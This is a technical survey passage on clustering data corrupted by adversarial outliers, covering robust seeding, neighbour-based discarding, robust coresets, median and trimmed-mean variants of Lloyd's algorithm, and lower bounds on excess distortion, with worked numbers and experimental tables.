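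In the proof, a cluster is bad if its cost with the current candidates is more than five times its lowest possible cost. If the bad clusters together contain at most δn samples, the method can discard them all, and the remaining clusters cost at most 5 OPT in total. Otherwise, a draw hits a bad cluster with probability at least δ/2, because half of the sampling distribution is uniform. If it does, then with probability at least 1/30 the drawn sample lies within √2 times the cluster's root-mean-square radius of the cluster's mean. Adding that sample as a candidate reduces the cluster's cost to at most three times its lowest possible cost, so the cluster is no longer bad.

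Mixing does not keep outliers out of the candidates, as the two-group example shows.

| Chance that the second centre is the planted point | M = 20 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means++ | 7% | 67% | 99.5% |
| Half k-means++, half uniform | 4% | 34% | 50% |
| Squared distance capped at 100 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Uniform | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The mixture only ensures that the real clusters get candidates too, and a later step has to pick the right k candidates. Trying every subset takes time exponential in k, so Deshpande and colleagues ran a weighted k-means++ on the candidates in their experiments. The factor 5 does not apply to that version. The extra discards are measured as a share δ of all the data. If 1 per cent of the samples are outliers and the method may discard only 1 per cent more than z, then δ = 0.0001, and the number of candidates is on the order of 10,000 for each cluster.

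*Improved Outlier Robust Seeding for k-means* (2023) changes the sampling distribution in another way. If outliers make up a constant fraction of the data, its method gives a constant-factor approximation, using a number of centres proportional to k and discarding slightly more than z points.

| Method | Cost at most | Centres | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara and colleagues | order log k × OPT | k | order z log k |
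| Bhaskara and colleagues | constant × OPT | (1 + c)k | constant × z |
| Grunau and Rozhoň | order OPT/γ | k | (1 + γ)z |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 5 OPT | order k/δ | z + δn |

### Discarding points with distant neighbours

Jiang and Zhou's nearest-neighbour method discards the z samples whose 2z-th nearest neighbours are farthest away. It uses exactly k centres, but requires every cluster in the optimal trimmed solution to have at least 3z points.

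Let T be the smallest 2z-th-neighbour distance among the discarded samples. The factor 9 came from the case where a wrongly discarded sample lies T/2 from its nearest optimal centre and a wrongly kept sample lies 3T/2 from its nearest optimal centre. To see why no other case is worse, suppose the method makes s mistakes of each kind. Let λT be the smallest distance from a wrongly discarded sample to its nearest optimal centre, and μT the largest such distance for a wrongly kept sample. The wrongly discarded samples contribute at least sλ²T² to the optimal solution's objective, and two further bounds apply.

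1. If λ < 1, at least z members of one cluster lie (1 − λ)T or more from its centre. Since z ≥ s, OPT is at least sT²(1 − λ)².
2. If μ > 1, the farthest wrongly kept sample has at least 2z others within T, of which the optimal solution discards at most z. The rest are each at least (μ − 1)T from every centre, so OPT is at least sT²(μ − 1)².

With the optimal centres, the mistakes add at most sT²(μ² − λ²) to the cost. The lowest cost of the remaining samples, as a multiple of OPT, is therefore at most

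1 + (μ² − λ²)/max{λ², (1 − λ)², (μ − 1)²}.

The worst case is λ = 1/2 and μ = 3/2, which gives 1 + 2/(1/4) = 9. Jiang and Zhou say their analysis is not tight, so the true factor may be lower.

The number of neighbours K has to grow with the number of outliers z because the adversary can place outliers close together. Suppose z = 100 and the adversary puts all 100 planted points at one distant spot. With K = 10, every planted point has its tenth neighbour at distance zero, so the method keeps them all and discards 100 real samples from the edges of the groups. With K = 200, a planted point has only 99 other planted points as neighbours, so its 200th neighbour is a distant real sample. K must also stay below the size of the smallest cluster, or real samples would have distant K-th neighbours too. If every cluster has at least cz points, Jiang and Zhou's analysis gives the lowest factor at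 K = (c + 1)z/2, halfway between z and cz.

An older heuristic scores each sample by the sum of the distances to its K nearest neighbours. Colluding outliers can also exploit this score, because the distances between them add almost nothing to it. Jiang and Zhou leave out the z nearest neighbours and sum the distances to neighbours z + 1 to cz. For c = 3, each of the two bounds involves 2z samples instead of z, so the terms (1 − λ)² and (μ − 1)² double and the worst case falls from 9 to 5.98.

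| Smallest cluster | k-means, one neighbour | k-means, sum of distances | k-median, sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2z | 14.30 | 9 | 3 |
| 3z | 9 | 5.98 | 2.15 |
| 5z | 5.98 | 4.21 | 1.70 |
| 10z | 3.99 | 2.96 | 1.41 |

These factors multiply the approximation ratio of the ordinary algorithm. For k-median, OpenAI's September 2026 algorithm for clean data has a ratio of 1.736 + η. The resulting ratio is about 3.73 when every cluster has at least 3z points, compared with 6.994 when clusters may be small.

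### How it performed on real data

Jiang and Zhou tested both versions, which they call OKMeans and OKMeans2, on four datasets:

- SKIN, with 245,057 points in 3 dimensions;
- SUSY, with 5 million points in 18 dimensions;
- SHUTTLE, with 43,500 points in 9 dimensions;
- KDDFULL, with 4.9 million points in 37 dimensions.

They used k = 3 for KDDFULL and k = 10 for the others, and scaled every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They added 1 per cent of random points to SKIN and SUSY, drawing them uniformly from a cube with every coordinate between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10. In the other two datasets, they treated the members of the rarest classes as outliers, which gave 17 points in SHUTTLE and 45,747 in KDDFULL.

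The baselines included ordinary k-means++, robust k-means++ and three other methods. NKMeans removes samples far from dense regions. IKMeans and TIKMeans draw about k/γ centres by adaptive sampling and then reduce them to k. Before that reduction, TIKMeans has a proven approximation ratio of 4 when it discards (1 + γ)z points. For the two largest datasets, the table gives the average trimmed cost over ten runs, in units of 10⁷, and the average time on a 32-core server. The SUSY results use the wider cube.

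| Method | SUSY cost | SUSY seconds | KDDFULL cost | KDDFULL seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKMeans | 4.87 | 12.9 | 4.02 | 9.5 |
| OKMeans2 | 4.88 | 13.4 | 4.25 | 10.3 |
| NKMeans | 4.94 | 17.5 | 3.47 | 14.9 |
| TIKMeans | 5.27 | 89.2 | 3.32 | 49.9 |
| IKMeans | 5.33 | 42.1 | 3.94 | 21.4 |
| Robust k-means++ | 5.97 | 74.1 | 4.85 | 40.4 |
| Ordinary k-means++ | 5.17 | 9.7 | 6.12 | 6.9 |

OKMeans had the lowest average cost on SUSY. On KDDFULL, its best run (3.308) was slightly better than TIKMeans' best (3.318), but its average was 21 per cent higher because its runs varied a lot. TIKMeans also had the lowest average on SHUTTLE and on both versions of SKIN.

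The running times are not directly comparable because OKMeans, OKMeans2, NKMeans and ordinary k-means++ ran on uniform random samples of the data, which for SUSY and KDDFULL contained 70,000 points. OKMeans needed sampling because it compares all pairs of points, which takes about 5,000 times as long for 5 million points as for 70,000. Much of OKMeans's speed advantage over TIKMeans probably comes from the sampling.

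The added outliers were also mild, and their positions were not coordinated. On SUSY, the average squared distance between two random real points is 36, since each of the 18 coordinates contributes 2, while between a real point and an outlier from the wider cube it is about 618. After k-means++ picks a typical first centre, the outliers therefore have only about 15 per cent of the sampling weight for the next one, and less than 5 per cent with the narrower cube. This may explain why the average cost of ordinary k-means++ on the narrower version was within 2 per cent of the lowest.

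On KDDFULL, the average cost with K fixed at 2, 5 or 10 was between 4.37 and 4.63, compared with 4.02 for OKMeans. But the standard deviation of OKMeans over its ten runs was 0.77, so the difference could be due to chance. On the other datasets, small values of K did about as well.

A method with a low trimmed cost could still miss many of the designated outliers. On SHUTTLE, OKMeans discarded only about three of the 17 (17 per cent), and no baseline did better. On KDDFULL, every method found between 55 and 63 per cent. Members of a rare class can lie close to the common classes, and discarding such points does little to lower the trimmed cost.

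### When a random sample is enough

When OKMeans computes its neighbour distances on a random sample, the factor 9 bounds the trimmed cost on that sample only. Ding, Huang and Yu (2019) note in *The Effectiveness of Uniform Sampling for Center-Based Clustering with Outliers* that a small sample may avoid the outliers but represents the real groups poorly, while a large sample contains an unknown number of outliers.

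On SUSY, for instance, a sample of 70,000 points contains 693 outliers on average, with a standard deviation of about 26. Nearly half of all samples contain more than that, and a method that discards exactly 693 points must then pass at least one outlier to ordinary k-means. This does little harm when the outliers lie inside a cube, but an adversary who places them all extremely far away could ruin the clustering nearly half the time. Discarding about 80 more points from the sample would make this rare.

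Ding and colleagues prove that uniform sampling works if the optimal clusters are large compared with z. For k-centre, if every cluster has more than z points, running a method with approximation ratio ρ on the sample gives a ratio of ρ + 2 on the whole dataset, with exactly k centres and z discarded points. They prove similar results for k-median and k-means. The sample size needed depends on the smallest cluster's share of the data, not on n. For ten equal clusters and a 1 per cent chance of failure, about 70 samples are enough to hit every cluster, and about 23,000 are enough to estimate every cluster's size to within 10 per cent. If the smallest cluster has only 0.1 per cent of the data, estimating the sizes that accurately takes 2.3 million samples.

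### Summaries that work for every choice of centres

A coreset is a small weighted subset of the data that gives nearly the same clustering cost as the full dataset for every set of k centres. A coreset for the trimmed cost must match the full dataset's trimmed cost to within a factor of 1 ± η for every number of discards up to z. Discards are counted by weight, so discarding a point with weight 5 counts as five discards. An analyst can build the coreset once and run slow algorithms on it. If an algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of ρ on the coreset, its ratio on the full data is at most ρ(1 + η)/(1 − η).

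The size of a coreset for ordinary k-means doesn't depend on n, but for the trimmed cost it must grow with z. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Near-optimal Coresets for Robust Clustering* with an extreme case. If k = 1 and z = n − 1, the trimmed k-median cost of a centre is its distance to the nearest sample. A centre placed at a sample missing from the coreset has a true cost of zero but a positive cost on the coreset. This relative error is infinite, so the coreset must contain every sample.

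The same thing can happen when outliers are rare. Suppose a million samples lie at one spot and z + 1 others are scattered far away, with k = 2. If both centres are at the common spot, one scattered point remains after z discards, so the true cost is positive. For its cost to be positive too, the summary must give the scattered points a total weight above z. If one centre then moves to a scattered point that the summary leaves out, the true cost falls to zero, because the other z scattered points can be discarded. The cost on the summary stays positive, because discarding a weight of z still leaves some of the scattered weight. A summary that leaves out any of the z + 1 scattered points therefore fails.

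The 2022 construction starts from a rough solution, such as one from capped sampling, and keeps all of that solution's outliers in the summary. It divides the other points into rings around their centres, so that distances to the centre differ by at most a factor of 2 within a ring. It samples uniformly from the important rings and merges the rest into groups. It then replaces each group with the points nearest to and farthest from the centre, weighted to preserve the group's size and its clustering cost at the rough centre.

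The resulting summary has on the order of z + k³/η⁵ points for k-median and z + k³/η⁸ for k-means, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments, summaries of 500 to 5,000 points were more accurate than uniform samples of the same size. They made both k-means-- with capped seeding and a local search algorithm about 100 times faster.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Tight Robust Coresets for k-Medians Clustering*, bring the size for k-median down to order z + kd/η² in spaces of dimension d, for two standard notions of dimension. Up to logarithmic factors, no construction can do better in the worst case. The difficulty in the proof is that a tiny move of the centres can completely change which samples are discarded. In Euclidean space of any dimension, their bound is of order

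z/η + min{k^(4/3)/η², k/η³}.

Apart from z/η, this is the size of an ordinary coreset. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Coreset Bounds for (k, z)-Clustering in Euclidean and Doubling Metrics* that ordinary coresets cannot be smaller in the worst case, again up to logarithmic factors. A natural conjecture was that z plus the ordinary size would be enough for the trimmed cost.

Huang, Li and Wu disproved this in *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces* (November 2026). The best possible size has a third term, min{k z^(1/3)/η^(4/3), k/η³} for k-median and min{k√z/η, k/η⁴} for k-means. In the ordinary problem, when a set of centres reveals an error in one part of the summary, the samples in other parts also add to the clustering objective, so the relative error is small. When z samples may be discarded, many of those contributions disappear and the same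 error becomes relatively larger.

For k-means with k = 10, z = 10,000 and η = 0.1, and with constants and logarithms left out, the three results give these sizes:

| Result | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | z + k³/η⁸ | 100 billion |
| 2025 | z/η² + k^(3/2)/η² | 1 million |
| November 2026 | z + k^(3/2)/η² + k√z/η | 23,000 |

If the corrupted fraction ε stays fixed, z grows in proportion to n, and so must the size of any coreset that works for every dataset. With 10 per cent corruption, a coreset for the scattered-points example can be at most ten times smaller than the data, which makes a quadratic-time algorithm at most about 100 times faster. Uniform samples can be much smaller because they only have to lead to good centres, and only for data with large clusters.

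## Can the true group labels be recovered?

A low trimmed cost doesn't guarantee correct labels. Proving anything about labels requires a model of how the real groups arise. The usual model has k unknown true centres, and each of the N real samples is one of these centres plus random noise. The noise has mean zero, spread at most σ in every direction, and sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The adversary sees all N samples and then adds points anywhere.

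### The best possible rate on clean data

Suppose the data form two groups of equal size with normal noise, and the analyst already knows both centres. The best rule is then to give each sample the label of the nearer centre. A sample gets the wrong label only if its noise carries it more than Δ/2 towards the other centre, which happens with probability at most

exp(−(Δ/2)²/2σ²) = exp(−Δ²/8σ²).

For Δ = 6σ the formula gives 1.1 per cent, while the exact probability is 0.135 per cent. They differ because the formula leaves out a factor that changes much more slowly than the exponential. Theorists mostly ignore such factors and compare methods by the constant that divides Δ² in the exponent, which is 8 here.

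Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and Its Variants*, proved that no method can improve on the constant 8 in the formula as Δ/σ grows. If Δ/σ stays fixed, the worst-case mislabelling rate stays above some positive level regardless of the number of samples. They also proved that, on clean data and with a good starting point, Lloyd's algorithm reaches the optimal rate within about 4 ln N iterations, or 28 for 1,000 samples. In their simulation with ten groups of 100, the rate levelled off close to the optimum after only four iterations. By the formula, fewer than one sample in 1,000 is mislabelled once Δ exceeds about 7.4σ.

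Lloyd's algorithm needs a more accurate start when some groups are much farther apart than others. Let λ be the largest distance between two true centres divided by the smallest. Lu and Zhou require the initial share of wrong labels in every group to be below about 1/(2λ). Suppose three groups of 100 samples lie at 0, 10 and 1,000, so that λ = 100. If two samples from 1,000 start with the label of the middle group, the mean of that group is 29.4. The samples at 10 are then closer to 0, so the algorithm moves them to the first group and the middle group disappears.

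### Replacing the mean with a median

Jana and colleagues change one step of Lloyd's algorithm. Their method still gives every sample the label of the nearest centre in Euclidean distance, but it then moves each centre to the coordinatewise median of its samples, which is the median taken separately in each coordinate. In the example with groups at 0, 10 and 1,000, the middle centre stays at 10 despite the two wrong labels.

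With 50 samples at 0, 50 at 10 and one point planted very far away, the k-median clustering with the smallest total distance from points to their centres merges the two real groups. The median method still keeps them apart if it starts from centres at 0 and 10, but it merges them if one starting centre is the planted point.

The theorem lets the adversary add up to (1 − δ)αN points, where αN is the size of the smallest real group and δ is between 0 and 1. It has three further conditions:

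- The smallest group has at least a constant times log N samples.
- The groups are far enough apart that Δ/2σ > C√(d/(αδ)), where d is the dimension and C an unspecified constant.
- Every starting centre is closer to its true centre than Δ/2, by a small margin. Alternatively, the analyst can start from labels, if a little more than half of each real group has the right label and a little more than half of each estimated group, outliers included, belongs there.

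From the second iteration on, the mislabelling rate is then at most exp(−(1 − s)Δ²/8σ²), where s shrinks towards zero as the separation grows. This is the optimal rate for clean data.

With ten groups of 100, for example, δ = 0.2 allows 80 outliers, or 7.4 per cent of the final sample. Every method can fail with 100 outliers, so the theorem comes close to the largest number that any method could tolerate. But the required separation grows as 1/√δ as δ shrinks, so it is about 2.2 times as large for 80 outliers as for none, and ten times as large for 99.

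The theorem also allows a probability of failure that includes the term 2k² exp(−Δ/8σ). For k = 2 and Δ = 6σ, this term is 3.8, which is above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To bring the term below 5 per cent, Δ must exceed 40σ, and at that distance a sample from clean normal data would almost never fall on the wrong side. The result describes how the error shrinks for very well-separated groups but gives no usable figure for groups that overlap slightly.

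### Why a majority of correct labels is enough

The proof has three stages. The first shows that rough centres give mostly correct labels. Suppose every starting centre is within ΛΔ of its true centre, with Λ below one half. A noiseless sample is then at most ΛΔ from its own starting centre and at least (1 − Λ)Δ from any other, so it takes a lot of noise to produce a wrong label.

Suppose the smallest group loses at most a share τ of its own samples in this step and gains at most ταN samples from other groups. In the worst case it also receives all (1 − δ)αN outliers. Its own samples still make up at least

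(1 − τ)/(2 − δ)

of the estimated group, which is a majority if τ < δ/2. With 80 outliers and a smallest group of 100, a labelling error of up to 10 per cent is therefore harmless.

The second stage uses this majority to bound the error of the median. For example, if a one-dimensional group has 100 real samples and 80 outliers, all far to the right, the median of the 180 points is about the 90th smallest, which is the 90th percentile of the real samples. For normal noise this is 1.28σ from the true centre, however far away the outliers are.

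In the third stage, the method relabels the samples using centres whose errors are small compared with Δ. Suppose two groups lie on a line with Δ = 6σ, and the adversary has moved one centre outwards by 1.28σ. The boundary moves by 0.64σ, and the mislabelling rate rises from 0.135 to about 0.46 per cent. As Δ grows, this shift changes the exponent by a smaller proportion, so the constant 8 in the exponent still holds. The rate is "optimal" only in this limiting sense, and at moderate separations an adversary can still increase the number of wrong labels several-fold.

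Good labels then give good centres, which give good labels again, so later iterations cannot undo the result. Jana and colleagues note that Lloyd's algorithm usually needs more iterations because a low mislabelling rate doesn't guarantee an accurate mean.

The factor √d in the separation condition comes from the second stage. An adversary who places the 80 outliers in a far corner of the space moves the median by 1.28σ in every coordinate. The estimated centre is then off by 1.28σ√d, or 12.8σ in 100 dimensions, and groups closer than that may be impossible to separate. Jana and colleagues suggest first projecting the data onto k dimensions, which should replace d by the smaller of d and k, but they omit the proof. Other methods depend much less on the dimension.

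### Why Manhattan distance gives worse labels

The coordinatewise median minimises the total Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate. The standard algorithm built on this median also uses Manhattan distance to assign labels, so that both steps lower the same objective. The hybrid of Jana and colleagues lacks this property, so the usual argument that the algorithm must stop does not apply. They end a run when the centres barely move or after 100 iterations.

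Assigning points to the nearest centre by Euclidean rather than Manhattan distance can give more accurate labels. Suppose the true centres are (0, 0) and (3, 1), and a sample from the first group lands at (1.1, 1.1). The sample is closer to its own centre in Euclidean distance (1.56 versus 1.90) but closer to the other centre in Manhattan distance (2.0 versus 2.2), so only Euclidean distance gives it the right label.

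Under Manhattan distance, the shortest noise vector that takes a sample from the first group to the boundary is (1, 1), with squared length 2. Under Euclidean distance, it is half the vector between the centres, with squared length 2.5. Normal noise w has a density proportional to exp(−|w|²/2σ²), so the best exponent for the mislabelling rate falls from Δ²/8σ² under Euclidean distance to Δ²/10σ² under Manhattan distance. For these centres and Δ = 6σ, the mislabelling rate rises from 0.135 to about 0.23 per cent, even if the analyst knows both centres exactly.

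Jana and colleagues prove that, in every dimension above one and for any C below 2, labelling points by Manhattan distance has an error of at least exp(−Δ²/((8 + C)σ²)) for some well-separated centres, even without outliers. When the two centres differ in only one coordinate, or by the same amount in every coordinate, the exponent is as good as for Euclidean distance.

Manhattan labelling can be better when the corruption changes single coordinates of real samples. It worked well in an experiment in *A New Perspective on Clustering* (2026) with three groups in 40 dimensions, where each corrupted sample was a real one with a spike of 7 or −7 added to one random coordinate. If two centres differ by v in that coordinate, the spike changes the difference between the sample's Manhattan distances to them by at most 2|v|, whereas the difference between its squared Euclidean distances changes in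 proportion to the spike. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the adversary leaves the real samples alone.

### How the median version performed

Jana and colleagues compared their hybrid with Lloyd's algorithm and with the version that uses Manhattan distance throughout. They simulated four groups of 100 points in ten dimensions with σ = 2, drew the true centres at random from a sphere of radius 5, and added 0 to 80 outliers. They ran each setting 5,000 times, starting the algorithms from random samples or from the true centres.

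Lloyd's algorithm did well without outliers, as expected, since the mean is more accurate than the median for normal data. Its error grew quickly as outliers were added. Both median methods were less affected, and the hybrid mislabeled fewer points than the Manhattan version. The outliers came from a normal distribution around the origin with a spread of 10, so they typically lay about 32 from the origin, four times as far as the real samples. When Jana and colleagues reduced this spread enough, Lloyd's algorithm was again the best of the three.

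In another experiment, 40 outliers formed one compact group, which was moved up to 100 away from the origin. The error of Lloyd's algorithm rose, then levelled off at a high value once the outliers had their own centre. The hybrid's error also levelled off, but at a much lower value. Both methods are vulnerable to random starts, because with 40 outliers among 440 points and four starting centres, about 32 per cent of runs have at least one outlier as a starting centre.

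These groups were much closer together than the theorem requires. Two random points on the sphere are about 7 apart, or 3.5σ. The simulations therefore support the method where the proof doesn't apply, but only against outliers that weren't placed adversarially.

To test on real data, Jana and colleagues took 100 images each of the letters A, C and F, described by 16 measurements per image, and added up to 80 outliers, which were images of other letters. The hybrid had the lowest mislabelling rate in every setting, even with no outliers. They also clustered the handwritten digits 0, 2 and 5. The hybrid was again the best when all the outliers were 8s. When the outliers came from all seven remaining digits, it was the best up to about 70 outliers.

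### Averaging around the most central point

*A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models* (Jana, Fan and Kulkarni, 2024) replaces the median with a trimmed mean and also provides the starting centres. For each sample in a group, the method finds the smallest ball around that sample that contains a fixed share of the group. The group's new centre is the average of the points in the smallest of these balls. For the group 0, 1, 2, 4, 100 and a share of 60 per cent, the smallest ball is centred on 1, has radius 1 and contains 0, 1 and 2, so the new centre is 1.

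The theory covers noise with heavy tails. Let G(x) be a bound on the probability that a sample's noise is longer than xσ. From a good start, the expected mislabelling rate after two iterations is at most

k² G(Δ/2σ − c) + 8k exp(−αN/4),

where c depends on G and α. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in the worst case than a constant times G(Δ/2σ + c′), even if it knows the true centres. The two bounds differ by a factor that depends on k and by the shifts c and c′.

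Heavy tails make accurate labels much harder to recover. If G(x) = 1/x², the main term is about 1 per cent at Δ = 20σ and falls to 0.01 per cent only at Δ = 200σ. For normal noise in one dimension, the formula exp(−Δ²/8σ²) gives 0.01 per cent at Δ = 8.6σ.

The proof also requires extreme separation. For this G, Δ/2σ must exceed exp(C/(0.6α)), where C is an unspecified constant. If C were 1, the threshold would be about 28 for two equal groups and 17 million for ten. The bounds establish the right rate for a small, fixed number of groups, and Jana, Fan and Kulkarni restrict their claims to that case.

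When an adversary adds points, the limit is again (1 − δ)αN outliers and the bound keeps its form, but the shift c grows as δ shrinks. The method also has to trim more of each estimated group. In the theorem, it discards 42.5 per cent when the data are clean and 49.2 per cent when δ = 0.2. It has to keep just over half so that a tight ball containing only outliers can't qualify when the group's own samples are in the majority.

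Jana, Fan and Kulkarni measure noise by its total length, and by that measure they are right that trimming by Euclidean distance avoids the median's factor √d. But for normal noise that length is itself about σ√d, so the trimmed mean needs Δ/2σ to be of order √d + √(1/(αδ)), compared with √(d/(αδ)) for the median. With ten equal groups, d = 10 and δ = 0.2, and ignoring constants, the trimmed mean needs about 10 and the median about 22.

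### Finding a safe start

The starting procedure looks for dense neighbourhoods. For two groups it works as follows:

1. It finds the sample whose nearest αN/4 points lie in the smallest ball. This sample is the first centre, and those points form the first group.
2. Among the remaining points, it finds the sample whose smallest ball covers nearly all of them, a share 1 − α/4. This is a candidate for the second centre.
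3. It scores the split by adding two radii, one for each centre, that cover a share 1 − α/4 of the centre's group.
4. It moves a small batch of points, those nearest the first centre, from the second group to the first, and repeats steps 2 and 3.
5. It returns the centres from the split with the lowest score.

The batches are necessary because the remaining points initially include much of the first real group, so the second centre could land in that group too. The score uses radii that ignore the farthest points, so a few distant outliers cannot inflate it as they would inflate a sum of squared distances. For more than two groups, the procedure picks the first centre in the same way, then runs the version for k − 1 groups on the remaining points after each batch.

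If the groups are far enough apart, then with probability at least 1 − 2k exp(−αN/4), every starting centre is within Δ/3 of a different true centre. Both the trimmed-mean and median methods can work from these starting centres.

The starting step tolerates far fewer outliers than the iterations that follow. For k = 2, the proof allows outliers to make up α²/32 of the data, which is 0.8 per cent for two equal groups. For larger k, it allows α²/(64k), which is one point in 1,728 for three equal groups and one in 64,000 for ten. For ten groups, the iterations alone can tolerate nearly 9.1 per cent. Jana, Fan and Kulkarni did not try to optimise these figures, so the procedure may tolerate more than they proved.

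Running time is the other difficulty. It is at most of order

(C k²/α²)^(k−1) × N²(d + log N)

for some constant C. With equal groups and the batch sizes from the theorems, the procedure examines 56 splits for k = 2, about 2.3 million for k = 3 and about 49 billion for k = 4, if the sample is large enough for batches that small. Each split requires another search through the distances between samples. In their experiments with two and three groups, Jana, Fan and Kulkarni moved ten points at a time, which keeps the number of splits manageable but is coarser than the theorem for three groups allows.

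The tests of the whole method used groups of 200 points in five dimensions, with centres at least 25 apart and noise from a t-distribution with scale parameter 5. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The table gives the average mislabelling rate over 150 repeats. Random guessing would mislabel about 50 per cent of points with two groups and 67 per cent with three.

| Degrees of freedom | Groups | Trimmed mean, robust start | Lloyd, robust start | Lloyd, k-means++ start |
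|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 4.3% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 12.8% | 32.2% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 36.4% | 41.1% | 57.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 32.2% | 49.5% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 42.2% | 65.2% | 66.4% |

The trimmed mean helped a lot when the tails were heavy. But with light tails and three groups, k-means++ gave a better starting point than the robust procedure, which probably failed in a few runs.

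On 100 images each of the letters X, M and A, the trimmed mean mislabelled 19.4 per cent, the median 24.5 per cent and Lloyd's algorithm 37.4 per cent, all from the robust start. Adding 20 images of the letter R as outliers raised these figures to 26.4, 27.5 and 38.8 per cent. The trimmed mean lost most of its lead over the median, and the remaining gap is about the size of the statistical error. With W and V as the real groups, the same outliers slightly lowered the error of all three methods.

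### Starting from a spectral method

*A Robust Spectral Clustering Algorithm for Sub-Gaussian Mixture Models with Outliers* (Srivastava, Sarkar and Hanasusanto, 2019) presents an earlier method that needs no starting centres. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of 150 points lie 10σ apart, and five outliers on the line midway between them make both k-means++ and a standard spectral method merge the groups. The paper's method computes a similarity exp(−|x − y|²/2θ²) for every pair of points, where θ sets the scale, and rounds it to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise. It then takes the k leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, which give each point k new coordinates, and runs k-means on those. A distant outlier has a rounded similarity of 0 to every real sample, so the adversary gains nothing by moving it farther out.

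The proof requires Δ ≥ 8σ√d and groups of roughly similar size. Up to constants, the error in the rounded matrix is then at most

k exp(−Δ²/64σ²) + k max{z/N, (log m)/m},

where z is the number of outliers and m the size of the smallest group, and a similar bound holds for the labels. The exponent is eight times smaller than the optimal one. Leaving out the other factors, the exponential falls to 0.1 per cent at Δ = 21σ instead of 7.4σ. Jana and colleagues quote a better version of the bound, with 33 in place of 64, which gives about 15σ. The term z/N is a more serious limitation because it doesn't shrink as the groups move apart. With 5 per cent outliers, the bound never falls below some multiple of 5 per cent.

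The median method can remove both weaknesses, because it only needs starting labels of which slightly more than half in each group are right. Jana and colleagues therefore propose starting it from the spectral method's labels. If those labels are good enough and the groups are far enough apart for the median theorem to apply, two iterations bring the exponent back to Δ²/8σ², with no added term for the outliers.

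## How well will centres learned from corrupted data fit new data?

Centres can be useful even when the data have no true groups. Suppose new points fall uniformly between 0 and 1. The best two centres are 0.25 and 0.75, with a distortion of 0.0208. If corrupted data give 0.3 and 0.8 instead, the distortion is 0.0221, so the excess distortion is about 0.0013. A mislabelling rate is undefined here because the points have no true labels, but excess distortion can be measured whenever the real distribution has finite variance, since a best set of k centres then exists.

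### An error that more data cannot remove

With one centre, the excess distortion is the squared distance between the learned centre and the true mean. Suppose the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ², and consider two distributions on the line. The first puts all its probability at 0. The second puts probability ε at σ/√ε and the rest at 0, so its mean is ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε and its variance is just under σ².

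An adversary who replaces a share ε of the points can change every σ/√ε to a 0. Making the rare value slightly rarer allows for random variation in how many of these points a sample contains. The analyst then sees only zeros under both distributions and returns the same centre. This centre is at least σ√ε/2 away from one of the two means, so the excess distortion can be εσ²/4 or more. For σ = 10 and ε = 0.01, the rare value is 100, the two possible means are 0 and 1, and the unavoidable excess distortion is 0.25, however large the sample. An adversary who adds points can also make the two distributions indistinguishable by placing the added points at σ/√ε.

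This floor has the right order. According to de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, the best possible error in a one-dimensional mean, with failure probability δ, is of order

σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε).

Squaring it gives an excess distortion of order σ²(log(2/δ)/n + ε). With 2 per cent corruption and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the two terms are equal at about 265 samples, and more data beyond that helps little.

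The unavoidable error is larger with several centres, because the adversary can erase a small cluster, as with the rare value 10 in the first section. Missing a cluster that holds a share ε of the data at a distance of σ/√ε adds about σ² to the error, however small ε is. So no error bound can shrink with ε unless every cluster holds more than a share ε of the real data.

Large clusters don't remove the problem entirely, as an adaptation of a distribution that Klochkov and colleagues used for clean data shows. In this version, 60 per cent of the real data is at 0, 12 per cent at each of −2 and −1, and 8 per cent at each of 1 and 2. With four centres for five positions, it is best for 1 and 2 to share a centre, because they hold less data than −2 and −1. An adversary who replaces 4 per cent of the points can leave 10 per cent at each of the four outer positions. The corrupted data would look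 the same if 1 and 2 had originally held more data than −2 and −1, so in one of the two cases the analyst merges the wrong pair. The distortion is then 0.06 instead of 0.04, an excess of 2 per cent of the variance.

If the outer positions hold half as much data and lie √2 times as far out, the variance stays the same but the excess doubles. In general, the floor is at least of order εV/α, where V is the expected squared distance of a real sample from the overall mean and α is the share of the data in the smallest cluster formed by the best centres.

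### Taking the median over blocks

Median-of-means is an old technique for estimating a mean from data with extreme values. Its clustering version works as follows:

1. Split the n samples at random into B blocks of equal size.
2. For a candidate set of centres, compute the average cost in each block.
3. Score the candidate set by the median of these B averages.
4. Return the set with the lowest score.

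In step 2, theorists subtract |x|² from each sample's squared distance. This changes the expected cost of every candidate set by the same amount, so the best centres stay the same. The remaining cost for each sample is the smallest value of |a|² − 2⟨x, a⟩ over the centres a, where ⟨x, a⟩ is the inner product. It grows only in proportion to |x|, so its variance is finite whenever the data's variance is. Bounding the variance of the squared distance itself would require a finite fourth moment.

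An outlier can shift the average of its own block by any amount, but it doesn't affect other blocks. If B is more than 2z, most blocks are clean, so the median of the block averages lies between the lowest and highest clean averages. With 2z blocks or fewer, the adversary can corrupt at least half of them, and the median can fall outside that range.

Using slightly more than 2z blocks is barely enough. With 20 outliers and 41 blocks, an adversary who lowers 20 block averages makes the median equal to the lowest of the 21 clean averages. With 80 blocks, the median stays within the middle third of the 60 clean averages.

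Using more blocks also makes each block smaller, and a small block can contain no points from a cluster. With 1,000 points and 20 outliers, a block must have fewer than 25 points. If a cluster has 5 per cent of the data, even a block of 25 will contain none of its points about 28 per cent of the time, since 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28. Such a block provides no evidence for placing a centre in that cluster.

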